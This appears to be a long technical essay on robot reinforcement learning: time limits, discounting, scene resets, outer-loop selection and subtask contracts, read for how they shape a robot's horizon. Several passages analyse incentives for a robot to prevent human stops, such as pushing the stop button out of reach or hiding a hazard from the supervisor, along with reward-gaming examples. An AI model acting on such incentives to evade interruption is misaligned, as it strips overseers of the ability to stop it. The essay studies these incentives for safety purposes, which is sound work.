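With this horizon, rewards lose value gradually the further away they are. A reward 10 seconds away keeps 37% of its value, one 30 seconds away keeps about 5%, and one a minute away keeps about 0.24%. A reward of 1,000 points a minute from now is therefore still worth about 2.4 points now, enough to outweigh a small immediate penalty. With a time limit, by contrast, the finite-horizon return gives no weight to any reward after $T$, however large.

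The effective horizon in seconds depends on both the discount factor $\gamma$ and how long a step lasts. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 2 seconds at 50 decisions a second and 50 seconds at one decision every half second. Fang and colleagues use 0.99 in the value function for their RECAP-style comparison method. RECAP itself doesn't discount, so only the end of the attempt limits how far its signal reaches. A robot making 10 decisions a second would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.9999965 to have an effective horizon as long as an eight-hour shift.

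### When a time limit isn't an ending

Many value functions learn one step at a time. After each step, the software computes a target for the estimate,

$$y=r+\gamma\,(1-d)\,\hat V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the robot has reached and $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated reward still to come from there. The terminal flag $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. When $d$ is 1, the estimate drops out and nothing later counts.

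Suppose the charger robot runs out of time with the prongs lined up, two seconds from success, and the value function estimates the remaining reward at 0.8. The target is zero if the software sets $d$ to 1 and about 0.79 if it sets $d$ to 0. In the second case, the robot gets credit for an insertion it didn't complete.

Pardo and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the time limit is there. If the robot must finish the job by then, the limit is part of the task, so the flag should be 1, and the policy should also receive the remaining time as an input. But developers often impose a limit only to restart practice from varied situations, while hoping for a policy that can keep going. The limit then interrupts a continuing task, so the flag should be 0. The method is called partial-episode bootstrapping because bootstrapping means training one estimate on another.

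Their experiments show how much the handling of the time limit matters. One uses a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When training treated the time limit as a true ending and the policy's input included the time remaining, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the last moment. It fell over, but too late to reduce its reward. When training instead bootstrapped at the time limit, episodes of only 200 steps (about a second and a half) were enough to produce a policy that hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours.

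In another task, a ball has to push a cube to a target. Each success earns 1 point, and a new target appears. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In later runs of 1,000 steps, the policy trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained to treat each time limit as the end, even though no training episode had been long enough to reward a long series of targets.

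The cube task has no terminal state, so reaching a target doesn't set the flag to 1. Whether success sets the flag matters more for Drexler's bounded services than how the time limit is treated. If a developer bootstraps at the time limit but treats success as a true ending, the estimate covers only the rest of the current job. If success is treated as one more step in a continuing task, the estimate also covers later jobs, limited only by the discount factor. Two laundry robots could therefore practise on identical short episodes, but training would reward only one of them for the state of the whole pile if success set the flag for the other.

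The hopping robot is also a hard case for the incentivized episode. Carlsmith's definition excludes predictions, such as estimates of future reward, so the robot's incentivized episode lasts a second and a half. Yet the researchers designed the training to produce indefinite hopping, and it worked. Carlsmith does mention predictions as one way short incentivized episodes could train systems that optimize over long periods. The commenter seems right here that directness is the wrong thing to look at.

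Treating the time limit as a true ending can also teach an agent to ignore what happens after it. Pardo and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the agent can jump at any time for 1 point, but lands in a trap where it loses 1 point on every later step. An agent that knows the time limit learns to wait until the final step and then jump, because losses after the limit don't count. A robot with a short, firm horizon has the same incentive to take benefits now and leave the bad consequences until after the episode is scored.

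The flag also doesn't always confine the policy as intended. If the policy's input doesn't include the time remaining, the episode sometimes continues from a given state and sometimes ends there, and the value estimates settle on an average. In a small grid world with a limit of three moves, an agent of this kind kept heading for the nearest goal even when it had too little time to get there, because its estimates included value from beyond the limit. Methods that learn from complete attempts avoid this problem by adding up the rewards actually received.

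RECAP's value function learns from complete returns. An attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure and incurs the penalty, so the time limit is a true ending. Amin and colleagues list the robot's observations as camera images and joint and gripper positions, with no clock. The robot can judge the time only by how far the work has progressed, so it would have trouble learning to gamble just before time runs out.

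### Stopping the robot inside the episode

Even a firm horizon of a few seconds leaves the policy with reasons to influence whatever happens within it, including what people do. Imagine that a person is watching the robot and may stop it. A stop counts as a failure and costs 100 points, and each second of work costs 1 point. On its present course, the robot has a 20% chance of being stopped. It could instead take a 5-second action that prevents the stop. The expected gain is

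$$0.20\times100-5\times1=15.$$

If stops carry no penalty, the 20 points disappear and the action only loses 5 points. With the penalty, preventing a stop raises the expected score whenever the chance of a stop is above 5%.

The calculation assumes that the action always works, that it doesn't otherwise affect the chance of success, and that stopped attempts take as long as the rest. It also ignores discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 10 decisions a second, a penalty 30 seconds away would count for about 5 points instead of 100, so the incentive is strongest when a stop is about to happen. Training can reinforce the action only if the robot has tried it, or something close to it, during practice.

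The robot would gain the same 15 points however it prevented the stop. It might slow down near a wine glass, so that the person has no reason to intervene. It might also turn so that the person can't see the glass, or push the stop button out of reach.

Removing the penalty does not necessarily make the robot indifferent to being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The shutdown carries no penalty, but the robot misses the reward it would otherwise have earned, so going outside earns it only 0.5 on average. It therefore learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes is the more important job.

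A penalty of one point per second can produce the opposite problem. If a stop ends the attempt with no further penalty when 20 seconds of work remain, it saves the robot 20 points, and training would favor behavior that provokes stops.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though no one will interrupt it again.

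Their formal version treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. When someone presses the button, the agent follows an imposed policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving", instead of its usual policy $\pi$. The combined policy is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\theta I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $I(h)$ is the probability that this history calls for an interruption and $\theta$ is the probability that a called-for interruption takes effect. It starts below 1, because an agent that always had to stop at the same point could never learn what lies beyond it, and rises toward 1 as learning continues. The agent is safely interruptible if its usual policy still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

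Some standard learning methods meet this condition and others don't. Q-learning trains its estimates on the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

which uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. If someone shuts the warehouse robot down outside, Q-learning still values being outside by the box it could have carried. A method called Sarsa uses the action the agent really takes next, so the shutdowns lower its estimate of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it draw the next action from the agent's usual policy when computing the target. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise identifies methods that can learn about one policy while following another as good candidates.

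Orseau and Armstrong's proofs of safe interruptibility for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and endless exploration of every action, conditions that no robot arm satisfies. They also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible.

A more important limit for robotics is that they assume the reward function is already correct and that interruptions are not part of the task. If developers add a penalty of 100 for stops to the reward, avoiding stops becomes part of the task, and Q-learning will learn to do it very well.

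The terminal flag offers a practical approximation to their idea. Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping suits any early end that isn't part of the task, and a human stop can be one. If the software keeps $d$ at 0 when someone stops the robot, the target includes the reward the robot could have expected by carrying on. With accurate estimates, the robot then gains nothing by preventing or provoking the stop. But including that estimated reward also extends the horizon past the stop. Marking the stop as a true ending shortens the horizon but restores the incentive to interfere with the stop. Developers can reduce the conflict by bootstrapping at stops while treating success as final, so that the estimate reaches only to the end of the current job.

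Making stops neutral has another drawback. If someone always stops the robot just before it knocks over the wine glass, the robot never breaks the glass and may never learn to avoid doing so. Orseau and Armstrong can ignore this problem because their reward function already accounts for the glass. In a robotics laboratory, the person's decision to step in may be the only sign that something was going wrong, so developers want to learn from it.

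### How robot methods score human takeovers

RECAP's reward rule has no term for takeovers. If an operator takes control, corrects a mistake and the box gets built, the attempt counts as a success and loses points only for the time it took. All the operator's movements receive the positive label, even though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally. The 15-point incentive therefore doesn't apply when a takeover leads to success, but it would apply to a stop that left the box unfinished if the raters counted that attempt as a failure.

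Rescues can introduce a bias in the other direction. Fang and colleagues warn that crediting the final success to every step also reinforces the mistakes that made the operator step in. Their own method applies the outcome label only to what the robot does on its own after the final takeover, and trains the robot to imitate the operator's movements.

That removes any explicit reward for avoiding takeovers, but Orseau and Armstrong caution in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. For example, a robot might carry trays by two equally good routes and use each half the time. On one route, a person stops it in a fifth of attempts because a child is passing. If training copies only uninterrupted successes, that route supplies 40 examples for every 50 from the other. If each new policy learns only from the latest round, the robot learns to avoid being stopped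 even though no one scores the stops, and after ten rounds it takes the interrupted route less than 10% of the time. The effect is probably small in Fang and colleagues' experiments, because operators stepped in only on failing attempts, about half of them, and the training method gives no weight to the robot's movements in failed attempts.

*BEE* (2026) uses human corrections to constrain reinforcement learning. The policy has to stay close to the corrections where they agree and has more freedom where they vary. The method averaged 91.2% success, against 57.5% for the better of two competing methods, and needed the fewest interventions on all three real-world tasks. A robot that makes fewer mistakes needs less help, so a falling intervention rate doesn't by itself show that the robot has learned to avoid its supervisors.

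Other developers do penalize takeovers. *RLIF* (2023) gives a negative reward to the action that leads to an intervention and trains the policy to minimize interventions. *GAINS*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), combines a takeover penalty with a task reward. Its real robots earn 10 points for success, lose 1 on the step just before a takeover and lose 0.05 for every ordinary step. Ignoring discounting, a robot should take up to 20 extra steps to prevent an otherwise certain takeover, or up to 4 to prevent one with a 20% probability. Success is worth 200 steps, so the task reward far outweighs the penalty for a takeover. But during practice the robot also compares several possible actions by their worst likely outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues intend to steer it away from actions that may trigger a takeover.

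People are not very consistent about when to intervene, so the penalty is noisy. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of failed attempts five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for the penalty to apply to an action that had little to do with the mistake.

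*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tests a takeover penalty on a simulated spacecraft. An emergency stop triggers when the lander descends too fast near the ground. A stop scores −1 and everything else scores 0. The policy trained with RLIF's objective learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed and was never stopped for landing badly.

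Pronovost and colleagues explain that many policies usually avoid stops equally well, and some of them are useless. If the supervisor stopped the lander after every wrong move, only the correct policy would avoid being stopped, so training for avoidance alone would be enough. A supervisor who reacts only to obvious danger gives much less information. The researchers' method also rewards the policy for staying close to an earlier one that has already learned something about the task, and the resulting lander touches down successfully. Most of the robots discussed here start from a policy that has learned the task by imitation, and some methods penalize departures from it, which should offer similar protection.

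### Limits that depend on the horizon and limits that depend on ability

The lander could not switch off the emergency stop. It avoided stops by leaving its job undone, which is a nuisance but not much of a threat. One way to judge whether a short horizon prevents worse behavior is to imagine a robot that understands its situation perfectly and ask whether that behavior would raise its score.

A charger robot that knows its owner will replace it next month can't improve its score on the present insertion by protecting itself from replacement, because the score is final long before then. More knowledge or a stronger arm wouldn't change this. The short horizon rules out a reward for self-protection, provided that the sum of rewards stops at the verdict, the software treats success as the end of the episode, and no one grades or selects policies by their longer-term effects. It does not rule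 out a policy that has somehow acquired a concern for next month.

Now suppose the same robot knows that the supervisor is about to stop it, that a stop counts as a failure, and that it could knock the stop button off the table in five seconds. The insertion phase lasts up to 20 seconds, so the robot has time to do this. If a stop is likely enough, knocking the button away raises the expected reward, and the short horizon does not remove that incentive.

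Today's charger robot lacks the knowledge and the opportunity to avoid being stopped. Its practice keeps it close to the socket and to the movements it learned by imitation, so training can't reinforce moving a stop button unless an attempt happens to include it. A mobile household robot could carry over general knowledge about people and switches from its pretrained model, and could move around the room while someone reached for the button. If its developers still scored a stop as an ordinary failure, the incentive to avoid stops, which is harmless in the charger robot, would start to affect what the household robot learned, even if its episodes were no longer.

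## What resetting the scene removes

If a robot knocks the stop button off the table during one attempt, the button is still on the floor when the next attempt begins, unless a reset puts it back. Ending the episode does not put it back, because that only marks where the software stops adding up rewards.

Ending an episode and resetting the scene are separate steps, though laboratories usually do them together. The distinction matters for robots that practice in the same room for hours, because each attempt is still scored when it ends but nobody resets the room between attempts.

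### Tidying up for the next attempt

Suppose a robot assembles one shelf after another and loses a point for every second it takes. At the end of an attempt, it could put its tools in order, which would take 5 seconds and save 8 in the next attempt.

If someone resets the scene, the tools go back to their starting places whatever the robot did. Tidying then loses the robot 5 points and saves it nothing, so training discourages tidying. This is true however the software assigns credit, because there is no saving to credit.

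If nobody resets the scene, the tools stay in order and the next attempt is 8 seconds shorter. But if the software credits each action only with rewards from its own attempt, the 8 points count only toward the next attempt's score, and tidying still counts as a loss of 5. Training therefore still discourages tidying, even though the robot would do better overall by doing it.

If the software also credits actions with rewards from the next attempt, tidying gains 3 points, so training favors it. This can happen when the value function treats success as one more step in a continuing task. Discounting may still cancel the benefit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 decisions a second, 8 points are worth less than 5 if they arrive more than about 4.7 seconds later.

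Most owners would welcome a robot that tidies its tools. But the same trade-off applies to any action that takes a little effort now and helps later, including moving the stop button out of reach before the next job.

A reset is the more reliable barrier because it works even if the software assigns credit in a way its developers didn't intend. However, a reset can be incomplete, since whoever puts the tools back may miss a screw under the table or a worn gripper. It also doesn't affect what carries over between attempts outside the scene, such as the policy's updated weights and any memory the robot keeps.

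### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Without a reset, everything depends on whether training really ignores later attempts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether developers can rely on this. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In their version, the other player is the agent's own past self. The agent chooses again and again, and its reward depends on its present choice and the one before:

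| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating gives up half a point now and gains one point in the next round, much as tidying gives up 5 to save 8. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. With the discount factor γ set to 0, training should count only the present round, and the agent couldn't observe its previous choice, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation would mean that training had taken later rounds into account, which the developer did not intend.

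Plain policy-gradient learners, which make an action more likely when a high reward follows it, almost always defected. Carlsmith discusses this result and admits some confusion about it. On average, training does not strengthen this simple learner's tendency to cooperate, even though cooperating puts it in a better position for the next round. Having cooperated adds one point to whichever action it chooses next, and its chance of choosing each action doesn't depend on the past. The effects of the extra point therefore cancel out over many rounds, leaving the half-point advantage of defecting.

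Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. They trained 10, 100 or 1,000 learners side by side. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly altered every learner's learning rate. It ranked learners by their reward in the last round of the interval. The game was the same, and each learner still trained with γ at 0, but large populations now often learned to cooperate. Short intervals made this more likely because the outer loop selected more often. Large populations are also more likely to contain an exceptionally cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

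In a second test, a predictor could make its next target easier to predict by deliberately making a poor guess. Again, ordinary training did not produce this behavior, but the outer loop often did.

### How cooperation gets through

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the learner trains on. A learner that has cooperated throughout an interval enters the last round with a history of cooperation, which adds a point to its score when selection happens. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over a given number of rounds. This loop produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

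Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it selected after every round, so there had to be another mechanism. The researchers attribute the cooperation to a correlation between a learner's usual behavior and its starting position. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it probably starts the round in the better position. Selection can then favor that learner without linking the reward to the earlier choice.

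In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, but the original, which has already defected once, earns −1/2. Once both have defected twice, both earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors.

Correlation can also mislead a single learner with no outer loop. With γ at 0, Q-learning estimates the value of each choice as the average reward it has brought so far. If a cooperative past were equally common before both choices, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent's history contains stretches of mostly cooperation and stretches of mostly defection. Let $p$ be the share of its cooperative choices that followed cooperation, and $q$ the share of its defections that did. The estimates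 are then

$$Q(\text{cooperate})=p-1,\qquad Q(\text{defect})=q-\tfrac12,$$

and cooperating looks better whenever $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than 1/2.

In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Both estimates stayed near −0.07, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.93 and a $q$ of about 0.43. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 ended this way, and cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 rounds. But the researchers had to give the agent an artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and begin the game as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the effect is possible but provides little evidence of how often it would arise by accident.

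Research prompted by economists' worries about pricing software has produced similar findings for pairs of learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes how the estimates of independent Q-learners can rise and fall together, sustaining cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can produce cooperation in the repeated game and reports the same behavior in experiments with deep neural networks.

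### Rotating learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more learners than rounds between selections, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation. Cooperating even lowers a learner's chance of being selected, because it raises a competitor's score.

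Rotation reduced cooperation almost to the level seen in ordinary training, and none of the Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time. Rotation worked less well with 10 learners and selection after every round, where up to 20% of choices were still cooperative.

Rotation failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender had to predict which articles people would click on. Its recommendations also changed users' interests and how often they used the service, so it could raise its accuracy by making its audience more predictable. An outer loop that selected for accuracy made the recommenders learn faster and also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it benefits from influencing users. Rotation didn't noticeably reduce the drift.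 Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, so that the best behavior in one is no longer the best in another.

A robotics company with identical workstations could rotate its policies among them fairly easily. Homes are more like the news service, since each has its own layout and residents with their own habits, and a policy that adapts to one home may do badly in the next.

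### Outer loops in robot training

Robot developers can create an outer loop without thinking of it as one. Carlsmith gives a toy example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the developer keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice something in early games to do better in the last one, this selection would favor the agents that did.

Selection among training methods already happens on real robots. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents ran experiments at up to eight stations, each with its own two-armed robot. The agents rewrote the training code, tested the resulting policies, and copied or abandoned one another's methods based on their success rates. They took more than an hour and a half to reach near-perfect pin insertion with one station, and about 40 minutes with eight.

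The coding agents' target was 50 successful insertions in a row, so the test covered far more time than any single attempt. But an automatic reset followed every attempt, so a policy couldn't make the fiftieth insertion easier by changing the scene during the first. If the reset had moved the arms back but left loose pins where they fell, the test would have favored policies that dropped pins in convenient places.

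Pooling data from many robots doesn't by itself let training credit an action in one attempt for results in a later one. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots that restocked groceries, made tea and juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. When an attempt ended within the period used to calculate a value target, the software left out any estimated value beyond the end of the attempt. The robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps, and the final policy reached an average score of 95%. *SOP* (2026) describes a similar system, in which training sped up roughly in proportion to the number of robots as it increased from one to four.

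Replayed data could also carry an influence between attempts, though less obviously. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on up to 96 robots sharing their experience. The policy learned to imitate their successful attempts, with extra weight on the parts that resembled moments just before a failure. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Different robots could be running different versions of the policy at the same time, but operators reset the scenes.

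In a fleet like this without resets, half the robots might run a version that happens to tidy up. Their attempts would start from tidy scenes and succeed, say, 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. After 100 attempts by each version, the training data would contain 90 successes with tidying and 75 without. Imitating those successes would make tidying more common, even though no attempt earned credit for helping the next. This is Krueger and colleagues' correlation in another form. It requires each robot to keep both its version and its room for several attempts, so frequent updates to a single shared policy should weaken it.

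Repeated deployment is another candidate. The $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ robot that made espresso for 13 hours started each drink with the scene as it was after the previous one, but its policy didn't change during the run. If a company ran several versions this way and built the next one from the most productive, a version that always put the portafilter down within easy reach would have an advantage.

Pooled data, repeated deployment and selection by success rate are established practice, but it is conjecture that they have taught any robot to give up reward in one attempt for the sake of another. The evidence that they could comes mainly from games far simpler than any robot task. The pressure to make that trade may also be weak, as Carlsmith thinks. Choosing the best of eight policies supplies at most three bits of information, however long the test lasts, while training adjusts the policy thousands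 of times between selections. If credit stays inside the episode, each adjustment discourages spending 5 seconds on the tools. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the outer loop had the stronger effect because it selected often from large populations, which would be expensive with real robots.

### Why developers want to stop resetting

Resets take up people's time. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) points out that waiting for resets is the main delay in much real-world robot learning, because data collection stops until someone restores the scene. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that ordinary training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to every few minutes. It suggests that people could reasonably step in every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

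Simply leaving out the resets works badly. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two existing VLAs in simulation to put objects on plates and other receptacles. With a reset after every task, both succeeded 65% of the time. With a reset after every four tasks, they succeeded 37% and 25% of the time, and with a reset after every 32, 0% and 2%. Objects drifted apart, fell off the table or ended up out of reach, after which the robot could earn no reward and so had nothing to learn from.

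Much of the loss was avoidable. Returning only the arm to its usual starting position, which needs no human help, raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every four tasks and by 10 points when it was reset every 32. Restoring the scene whenever an object had become unreachable helped most, raising the success rate from 14% to 64% with scheduled resets still 32 tasks apart. The simulator detected unreachable objects using information that a real robot would have to get from its cameras.

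Training without resets can hurt learning even when nothing breaks. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated arm to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, the arm collected the maximum reward by keeping the ball in the cup after the first catch, and it never learned to catch a ball hanging below.

### Forward and reset policies

Eysenbach and colleagues solved this by training two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the scene to roughly its starting state, for instance by tipping the ball out of the cup. A person has to help only if the reset policy fails several times in a row.

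The reset policy also has a veto. Before the robot carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, the software checks the reset policy's value function, and it permits the action only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}.$$

If the reset policy earns 1 for restoring the scene and 0 otherwise, its estimated value is its estimated probability of success. When this estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over early. More actions are permitted as the reset policy improves.

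In simulation, a robot that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one trained with ordinary resets, with half as many manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and scored higher in the end. In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

Real robots can now practice for hours with occasional help. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FIND, that does not restore a particular scene between attempts. It uses a vision-language model to choose a task that is possible from wherever the last attempt left the objects, favoring tasks the robot often fails. The tasks come in four pairs, and each task in a pair undoes the other: putting a cube in a bowl or taking it out, stacking or unstacking two cubes, opening or closing a drawer, and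 hanging up a mug or taking it down.

Over five training runs, the average success rate across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one run the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to fix the scene 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, a big improvement on a reset after every attempt but still much shorter than a day of working alone in a kitchen.

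FIND also links attempts in a way that resetting the scene wouldn't remove. When the robot fails at a task, the vision-language model is more likely to choose that task again, so the result of one attempt affects what the robot does in the next.

### What a robot earns for restoring the scene

In most of these systems, the reward gives a robot that restores its own scene no reason to prepare for its next attempt. Each attempt makes the next one possible because the developers arranged the tasks that way. Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy earns its reward for reaching a starting state, whether or not the forward policy then succeeds. In FIND, taking the cube out of the bowl is a task with its own reward of 1 or 0, just like putting it in. In *ENPIRE*, the reset is a fixed program.

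The veto in *Leave no Trace* is an intermediate case. In one grid world, the forward policy could reach either of two equally rewarding goals, but one was a trap it couldn't leave. The reset policy's veto mostly kept it away from the trap. What happens after the forward attempt therefore affects what the robot does during it. This influence is conservative because it favors actions the robot can undo.

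Sharma and colleagues distinguish two goals for training without resets. One is a policy that does well in separate attempts after training is over, such as cleaning a messy home. The other is good performance throughout the robot's working life, so that a home stays clean. They measure the second by the average reward per step:

$$\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

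This sum has no boundary between attempts. Tidying the tools gains 3 points by this measure, and any other preparation that saves more time than it takes also gains points. Sharma and colleagues consider it the ideal measure for robots that work continuously in changing surroundings, which describes a household robot fairly well.

*CRONOS* comes close to this. The training objective Wu and colleagues give adds up discounted rewards across successive tasks, so an action can in principle earn credit for making the next task easier. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 80 steps per task, a reward one task later keeps 45% of its value. The 8 seconds saved by tidying would count as 3.6, less than the 5 spent tidying, but a larger saving could make it worthwhile.

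Wu and colleagues also found that policies trained with fewer resets did better on sequences of tasks. On the second task of a familiar sequence, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training with a reset every four tasks, compared with 26% after training with a reset after every task. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 18%. The policies trained with fewer resets may have learned to leave the scene in a better state for the next task. They may also just have been more used to messy scenes. Their better results on single tasks that began with objects touching or piled up are some evidence for this. Letting each policy continue from scenes the other had left would help separate the explanations. If a policy trained with fewer resets prepares the scene, the other policy should do better when it takes over from it.

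Some roboticists deliberately build in such preparation. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a planner that factors in the expected effort of future tasks when choosing how to do the present one, and that can rearrange a home while the robot is idle. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applies the idea to larger homes. The planner adds the effort of the current task to the expected effort of the next one. Putting the tools in order takes 5 seconds and saves 8 if they are needed, so the planner would do it if the next task had more than a 62.5% chance of needing them. The formula leaves out any benefit beyond that task, and the developers can change how far ahead the planner looks by rewriting it.

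## What happens when short subtasks are chained

Within a single job, nobody usually resets the scene between one step and the next. A robot that opens a charging case, inserts an earbud and closes the lid has to begin each step wherever the previous one ended. It also needs every step to succeed, so small failure rates multiply. If three steps succeed 95%, 95% and 50% of the time, the robot completes the whole job about 45% of the time:

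$$0.95\times0.95\times0.50\approx0.45.$$

Raising the last step's success rate to 90% would bring the overall success rate to about 81%, while making one of the other steps perfect would bring it only to 47.5%. Even without a weak step, a long job often fails, since ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time.

If developers have the robot practice the whole job and reward it only at the end, a failure in the first step ends the attempt before the robot reaches the third, and a well-executed first step earns nothing if the third goes wrong. Training the weak steps separately gives the robot more practice where it needs it and a reward for each attempt. It also keeps each piece of training short, in line with Drexler's advice to divide long tasks into bounded ones. But a step can succeed by its own test and still leave the robot badly placed for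 the next one.

### Corrections under contract

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, present a method called PARTS (Policy Adaptation with RL on Targeted Subtasks). It starts from a VLA that has already learned the whole job from demonstrations, and keeps it frozen. For each weak step, reinforcement learning trains a small extra network that corrects the VLA's movements. While that step is active, the robot's command is

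$$a=\bar a+B\,M\,u,$$

where $\bar a$ is the movement the VLA proposes and $u$ is the learned correction, with each component between −1 and 1. $M$ blocks corrections to any part of the movement that developers want to leave alone, and $B$ limits the size of the rest.

A person writes a contract for each weak step. It states when the step may begin, what the network may correct, what counts as success and how much movement an attempt may use. One of the test jobs was sorting ten LEGO bricks into three bins by color. The VLA's demonstrations showed larger bricks, so the gripper often closed too little to hold the small ones. The contract for picking up a brick with the right arm closely matches Drexler's formula for a bounded service:

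| Contract term | For the LEGO grasp | Closest part of a bounded service |
|---|---|---|
| Entry states | Gripper open and close to the table, with a brick near its center and outside the bins | None |
| Allowed corrections | Gripper opening only, by at most half its range | Bounded resources |
| Success test | Brick lifted at least 5 cm and held for at least 1 second | Bounded result |
| Motion budget | Attempt ends when the budget runs out | Bounded time |

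The match is loosest on resources. The contract limits what the small network can add to a movement, but the frozen VLA still controls the approach, the lift and the trip to the bin. The contract also doesn't penalize side effects, such as a scratched brick.

In other respects the contract is stricter than Drexler's formula. The entry condition keeps the correction from acting when there is no brick to pick up, and the robot returns control to the VLA once it has a secure grip. The same two grasp corrections, one for each arm, serve all ten bricks. Drexler expected specialized services to combine this way, with some coordinating others. In PARTS, the coordinator is an ordinary program that checks the cameras and the robot's position and switches each correction on or off.

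Each correction is trained only on its own success test, and its value estimates don't extend past the end of the attempt. The researchers use the outcome of the whole job only for evaluation, so the reward for grasping a brick doesn't depend on whether the brick later reaches the right bin.

### What PARTS achieved, and what people still did

The whole jobs took 20 to 120 seconds, while the weak steps typically took 3 to 15. In the simplest job, a single-arm robot unplugged a cable from one router and plugged it into another. The robot already unplugged the cable reliably, so Su and colleagues trained only the insertion. After 29 minutes of practice, success on the whole job rose from 10 of 20 attempts to 19 of 20, and the average time for a successful attempt fell from 35.8 seconds to 20.1.

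On a two-armed robot, reported success rose from 32% to 61%. These figures appear to average two different measures. For the LEGO task, the researchers measured the share of bricks sorted before the deadline, which rose from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes of practice. For the earbud task, they counted complete successes, which quadrupled. These results fit the averages if earbud success rose from 10% to 40%, which would mean the robot still failed most attempts to insert both earbuds and close the case.

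With the same amount of robot time, training on the whole job did worse. One such method, which also updated the VLA, reduced cable success to 4 of 20, partly because it disrupted the unplugging that had worked before. Xu and colleagues' method, which trains only from a chosen point onward, reached 14 of 20. With 20 attempts per method, the gap between 14 and 19 is at most suggestive, but the drop to 4 is harder to attribute to chance.

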